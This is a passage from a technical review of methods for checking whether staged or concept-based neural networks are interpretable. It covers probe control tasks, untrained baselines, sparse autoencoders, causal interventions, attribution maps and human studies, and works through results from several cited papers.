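These figures come from the developer, Guide Labs. Outsiders can run the released model, but Guide Labs did not release the training code, which makes it harder to train a matching model without the concept layer. A forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This objection is wrong about the output step, where changing a concept's strength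 changes the scores by simple arithmetic. It is stronger for the layers before the concept layer. Those layers may already have determined the token, in which case the concepts describe the decision without showing how the model made it.

One answer to that objection is to name units throughout the network. Oskin's *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes a language model whose feed-forward units are all named operations on sets, or quantifiers such as "all" and "some". He reports that it matches a conventional baseline on benchmarks and that a person can trace a generated token to the units that produced it. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), he adds a training pressure that makes units less correlated, so that one concept sits in one unit and a person can edit it separately. He again reports no loss of quality. But a name such as "intersection" describes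 what a unit does with its inputs, and a person still has to find out which sets those inputs represent.

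## Checking the claims against other interpretability methods

Most of the evidence that staged networks are interpretable comes from one kind of measure at a time, such as a linear probe, a set of concept labels or the network's wiring. Any of these can give a favorable result for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Researchers have developed baselines and rival methods that can expose such cases. They have mostly tried them on ordinary networks, but a flaw in a measure also applies when it is used on staged networks.

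### Random labels as a check on probes

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang introduced the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives every word a fixed random tag, which the probe can only memorise. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

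They tested several probes on ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on real tags. But the wide probe learns random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Narrowing the hidden layer restored much of the selectivity, but dropout, the most popular remedy, did not reliably help. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

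Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to decode from the first layer, which helps a probe that tags by memorising words. In a staged network, the input's identity is usually especially easy to decode from the embedding stage, so accuracy alone may overstate how well that stage does relative to the higher-level stage.

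Control tasks, which test a probe on random tags, can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the usual classifier with a prompt to the language model. The method got 74.5% of random tags right, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. The assumption is doubtful because each random tag is tied to a particular word, so a representation that clearly identifies words makes the control task easier.

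High selectivity is not conclusive either, because the probe may still rely on something that correlates with the property, and the random labels did not test for this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

The control therefore has to match the shortcut in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will produce the right answer when it is patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves only the position effect to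 learn. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in area under the ROC curve for one model and 0.26 for the other.

In the staged speech networks, a probe for speaker identity might rely on a recording's background noise. A control would assign each recording a random speaker label and test whether the probe can learn these labels.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

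Unlike a random-label control, which changes only the task, an untrained baseline keeps the task and applies the same probe to a network with random weights. Probes on the isolated speech modules of Löwe and colleagues easily outperform this baseline.

The untrained baseline helps more when networks are divided by their wiring than when they are divided only by their training. A network trained end to end and one trained in isolated modules can start from the same random weights, in which case they share a baseline and it cancels when they are compared. Networks with different wiring also differ before training, and the wiring alone may make a property decodable, so a fair comparison has to subtract each network's own baseline.

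### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only test for properties that someone has thought of. Sparse autoencoders search for readable directions without labels, and they work on a network that is already trained. Researchers could therefore use them to measure how readable a staged network's representations are. They could also use them as an alternative to staging, because there is less reason to divide a network into stages if readable features can be extracted after training.

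The method rests on the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A single unit then responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ and reconstructs $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero. Training minimises

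$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The second term pushes most entries of $z$ towards zero, so a few active features have to reconstruct each activation. TopK autoencoders instead keep the $k$ largest entries and set the rest to zero. Each feature's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

Tens of thousands of features are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to explain them. They give the model texts on which a feature is active, and it writes a description. They then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active.

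### Random transformers get similar scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, added an untrained baseline to this procedure. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of those models. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation vector has numbers, with 32 active at a time. In their main test, a language model uses a feature's description to predict which examples correctly mark the tokens that activate the feature.

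For the largest model, the description scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations were also often similar. For the smallest models, the descriptions scored clearly higher after training.

One control used a trained model but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so "cat" had no consistent representation. It scored close to chance, which suggests that a consistent vector for each token is enough for a good score. A random network preserves that consistency, so a description such as "active on the word cat" is correct even though the network has learned nothing about cats.

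Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and randomised models when they used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity spreads over tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as it should if later features are more abstract. In randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise with depth. High entropy alone is weak evidence of abstraction, though, because the control with random token vectors also had high entropy.

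The study did not include staged networks, but one of its baselines would suit them. This baseline kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the layers after them, and its scores also resembled the trained model's. A good average score for a higher-level stage may therefore come entirely from token information that the embedding stage passed on. Repeating the measurement with the higher-level stage randomised would help test whether the score depends on what that stage learned.

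### Two scores with opposite verdicts

Whether an autoencoder helps can also depend on the score used. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compared autoencoder features with the raw units of DINOv2, an image model, on bird photographs.

Their autointerpretability score splits each image into 16 patches and has one model describe them in words. A language model then works out what a feature responds to, predicts its activity on new patches, and earns a score equal to the correlation between predicted and true activity. The monosemanticity score instead asks whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other:

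$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{l \ne i} a_i\,a_l\,S_{il}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's activity on image $i$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$, measured with another network.

| Layer | Monosemanticity, autoencoder | Monosemanticity, raw units | Autointerpretability, autoencoder | Autointerpretability, raw units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0605 | 0.0610 | 0.299 | 0.297 |
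| 5 | 0.0552 | 0.0609 | 0.397 | 0.277 |
| 8 | 0.0447 | 0.0612 | 0.297 | 0.238 |
| Final | 0.0500 | 0.0602 | 0.349 | 0.276 |

At every layer, the raw units have the better monosemanticity score but the worse autointerpretability score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind is enough.

The printed formula for monosemanticity may explain part of the conflict. It divides by the number of image pairs, whether or not the feature is active on them. A feature that is fully active on 1% of the images can score at most about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. A unit with an activity of about 0.5 on every image would score 0.06 if the average similarity were 0.24, even though its activity doesn't distinguish one image from another. The formula therefore favours units that are active on every image. In the study's main experiments, the sparsest type of autoencoder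 had the lowest monosemanticity in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the highest autointerpretability in six of them.

The autointerpretability figures also have a weakness, because the researchers had to discard cases in which the true and predicted activity were both zero throughout. In layer 2 this removed 181 of the 200 raw units that the selection procedure normally keeps. The autoencoder was barely sparse, with about half of its features active on a typical patch of the final layer. These results come from one image model and one dataset, so they are stronger evidence of how much a verdict can depend on the score than of which representation is better.

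### Information that a network represents but does not pass on

None of these methods tests whether the network uses what they find. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, checked this with a task whose solution has obvious steps. A transformer receives a number $N$ below 1,000, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a position $D$, and has to give the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

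$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is about 15.9, rounding down gives 15, and the remainder after division by 16 is 15. Based on the formula, a network might compute the power, then the quotient, then the answer.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers, which averaged 99.83% accuracy on unseen combinations of number and base. Linear probes found every step of the calculation. At the token for $D$, a probe predicted the power $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient. The answer appeared late in the network, at the positions that produce the output. A linear model given only $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained half of the variance in the quotient, so the probes were not merely exploiting simple correlations with the input.

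The order of these results fits a network that works in stages, but interventions did not support that interpretation. The researchers replaced the vectors that the output positions read from the $D$ token in one prompt with the corresponding vectors from a second prompt. If the $D$ token were passing on the quotient, a different $N$ or $B$ in the second prompt should have changed the answer.

| Difference between the prompts | Kept the original answer | Switched to the other prompt's answer |
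|---|---|---|
| Only $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore used this route only to determine which digit to report. Blocking the route in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%, so the early layers mattered most. A search for the smallest set of attention connections that still worked found mostly separate routes for $N$, $B$ and $D$, which met at the output. With about a fifth of the connections, the networks still reached 93.4% accuracy.

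Probes could already recover much of the quotient before training, which may partly explain why it was decodable afterward. At the $D$ token, training closed at most a third of the remaining gap. Darade and Thorat's narrow claim does not rule out that the output positions compute the quotient themselves, and they studied ordinary transformers. But with a staged network, it is also easy to assume wrongly that a decodable property is used. A probe at the interface may recover a property that the next stage never uses, even though all of that stage's input comes through the interface.

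### What removing a stage can show

Removing a stage or a stream tests whether the network depends on it. Kerce and Fox, for instance, used removals to show that their model needed both of its streams. But the size of the damage does not show whether the removed part was readable.

Measuring the damage from setting an interface to zero does not show whether the interface is easy to read unit by unit. A network might have one named concept on each axis of its interface. Rotating the interface so that every axis mixes all the concepts would make the units hard to read, but applying the reverse rotation to the next stage's first weights would keep the network's answers exactly the same. Setting the interface to zero would also do the same damage before and after the rotation, because a rotated zero vector is still zero.

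Deleting single units would distinguish them, though this may push the network into a state that doesn't occur in normal use. Patching in a value from another real input reduces this problem. An intervention tests readability when a person first says what a state means and predicts what changing it will do. Correcting a concept score, or suppressing one sense vector in a Backpack model, comes close to such a test.

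### Whether concept scores come from the right part of the image

Interventions on concept scores test the path from the interface to the answer. Attribution maps test the path from the input to the interface. Integrated gradients, a common method, compares an image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, such as noise, and gives pixel $i$ the contribution

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

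where $g$ is the concept score. The contributions add up to the difference between the two images' scores, and a map of them shows which pixels raised or lowered the score.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied this and two related methods to concept bottleneck models trained on bird photographs. The score for wing pattern depended on the entire bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) similarly reports that models did not need a bird's bill to be visible to predict its length.

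Training the stages separately stopped the concept scores from carrying extra information about the answer, but did not make them depend on the right pixels. Margeloiu and colleagues also trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from one concept at a time. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, much lower than the 0.59 to 0.80 achievable from the true concept value, so their scores must have carried extra information about the grade. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, as expected from the concept alone. Yet on the bird photographs, the maps of independently trained models also missed the leg.

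The likely explanation is that every bird of a species has the same concept labels in this dataset, even if the photograph hides its legs. A model can recognise the species from any visible part and infer the leg colour from the species. Margeloiu and colleagues also warn that attribution methods may be poorly suited to concept models, so the maps alone are not conclusive.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, using pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. When the cards appeared in many combinations, about 70–80% of the positive contributions to the score for most concepts came from the right card. In another version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, so the two and four of hearts,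 for example, appeared only together. The maps for most concepts then no longer highlighted the right card. One exception was the four of clubs, which appeared in two types of hand.

Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in every version, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem. The versions also shared the same architecture, which means the data determined whether the scores had the right source. Furby and colleagues also show that an undivided network spread its contributions over all three cards. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dividing the network, because the undivided network had no concept labels to learn from.

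Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoid attribution maps by changing the image and measuring the concept score directly. They find that many concept models react to changes outside the relevant region, even in datasets without misleading shortcuts. They used three kinds of change:

- **Worst-case changes** search for the alteration outside the region that moves the score most. This is a harsh test, since carefully chosen alterations can mislead many image classifiers.
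- **Natural changes** compare images with the same true concept value. As defined, this comparison takes the largest difference and lets the relevant region change too, so one badly misjudged image can produce a high figure.
- **Masking** covers the region that belongs to another concept. This is the easiest to interpret, because covering a bird's feet should not affect the score for its beak.

This problem is separate from leakage. A model can compute its score for leg colour from the beak even if the score is always correct and carries no extra information about the species.

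### What people prefer and what they can do

The most direct check is to ask people. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, showed 56 teachers predictions about whether four students would pass an online course, with explanations from four models. Two were InterpretCC designs. Feature gating selects a few of the 45 input variables for each student and ignores the rest. Group routing sorts the variables into named groups, such as effort and regularity, and gives each group its own small network:

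$$\hat y = \sum_i G_i(x)\, f_i(x_{\text{group } i})$$

Here $G_i(x)$ is the weight of group $i$, which is zero for most groups. The other two were a neural additive model and a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which learns its own concepts. The teachers rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Additive model | SENN | Group routing | Feature gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
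| Trustworthiness | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Helps with feedback to the student | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Completeness | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Conciseness | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Weighted total | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

Swamy and colleagues report that teachers preferred InterpretCC on four of the five criteria. This is true of feature gating, the version that teachers clearly rated highest overall. Group routing, the version divided into named parts, had almost the same total as SENN and the lowest rating for completeness. The teachers may therefore have preferred feature gating's short lists of variables to modules.

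The teachers stated their preferences but did not have to predict what a model would do, notice a mistake or choose a better way to help a student. The researchers also rewrote the explanations from SENN and the additive model for a non-technical audience, and acknowledge that presentation may have influenced the ratings.

A persuasive explanation can also leave out variables that affected the prediction. Swamy and colleagues say their models support statements that a prediction was made "because and only because" of certain categories. But the weights $G_i(x)$ come from a network that receives all the variables, so a variable in an ignored group can still affect the prediction by changing the weights of the other groups.

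Other studies measure what people can do with a feature. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) builds on an experiment in which participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Someone who understands the unit should choose correctly, whatever they think of the explanation.

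Such experiments are expensive (the one they used cost about $12,000), so Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a measure of image similarity. It matched people's choices fairly well in the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.71, but less well in later layers. A study of staging would most need the measure for higher-level stages, which are supposed to contain more abstract features, but it is least reliable there.

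Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their automatic score with human performance. The correlation was 0.62, but it comes from 14 images and has a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The 16 participants whose answers they used studied only two features, one for branches and one for water, yet the survey took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, a person would need more than 100 hours to study all 512 dimensions of a Smooth InfoMax module, and about 13 hours to study the 64 that carry most of the sound in its best case. Concentrating information in fewer dimensions could therefore save a reader many hours, provided that each dimension is as easy to understand as the branches feature.

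### Where the methods agree and clash

| Method | Question it answers | Result for staged networks | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with random labels | Could the probe have learned the task by itself? | No result here; the ELMo tests suggest that accuracy may flatter embedding stages | A clear record of word identity looks like a weak probe |
| Untrained baseline | How much of a score comes from training? | Isolated speech modules score far above random weights | Learned information may still go unused |
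| Sparse autoencoder | Can a tool find describable features without labels? | Tested on ordinary networks only | Simple token features score well, and scores disagree |
| Causal intervention | Does the output depend on this state? | Both streams of a two-stream model matter; concept corrections help some designs and harm others | Removing a whole stage gives the same result for readable and scrambled interfaces |
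| Attribution map or masking | Which part of the input produces a concept score? | Often the wrong part when concepts always occur together | Maps depend on the method, and masked images are unnatural |
| Ratings by people | Which explanation do people prefer? | Teachers preferred selected variables; named modules did little better than SENN | Preference is not understanding |
| Prediction tasks for people | Can people tell what a unit will respond to? | Tested on ordinary image models only | Slow, and covers few units |

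In several of these checks, a score that seemed to measure a property may have depended on recognising the input. The ELMo probe could memorise words, the autoencoder features in random transformers followed single tokens, and the bird models could infer a concept from the species. This problem is especially likely with a staged network, because its embedding stage is meant to encode the input.

In the arithmetic networks, the probes and the interventions were both right, because the quotient was present but the output did not depend on it at that location. The same holds for the playing cards, where the concept scores were accurate but came from the wrong place. The two autoencoder scores are harder to reconcile. Both are meant to measure how interpretable a feature is, but on average one is better for the autoencoder's features and the other is better for the raw units. Until researchers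 settle that conflict with tests on people, a staged network could do better on one such score and worse on the other.
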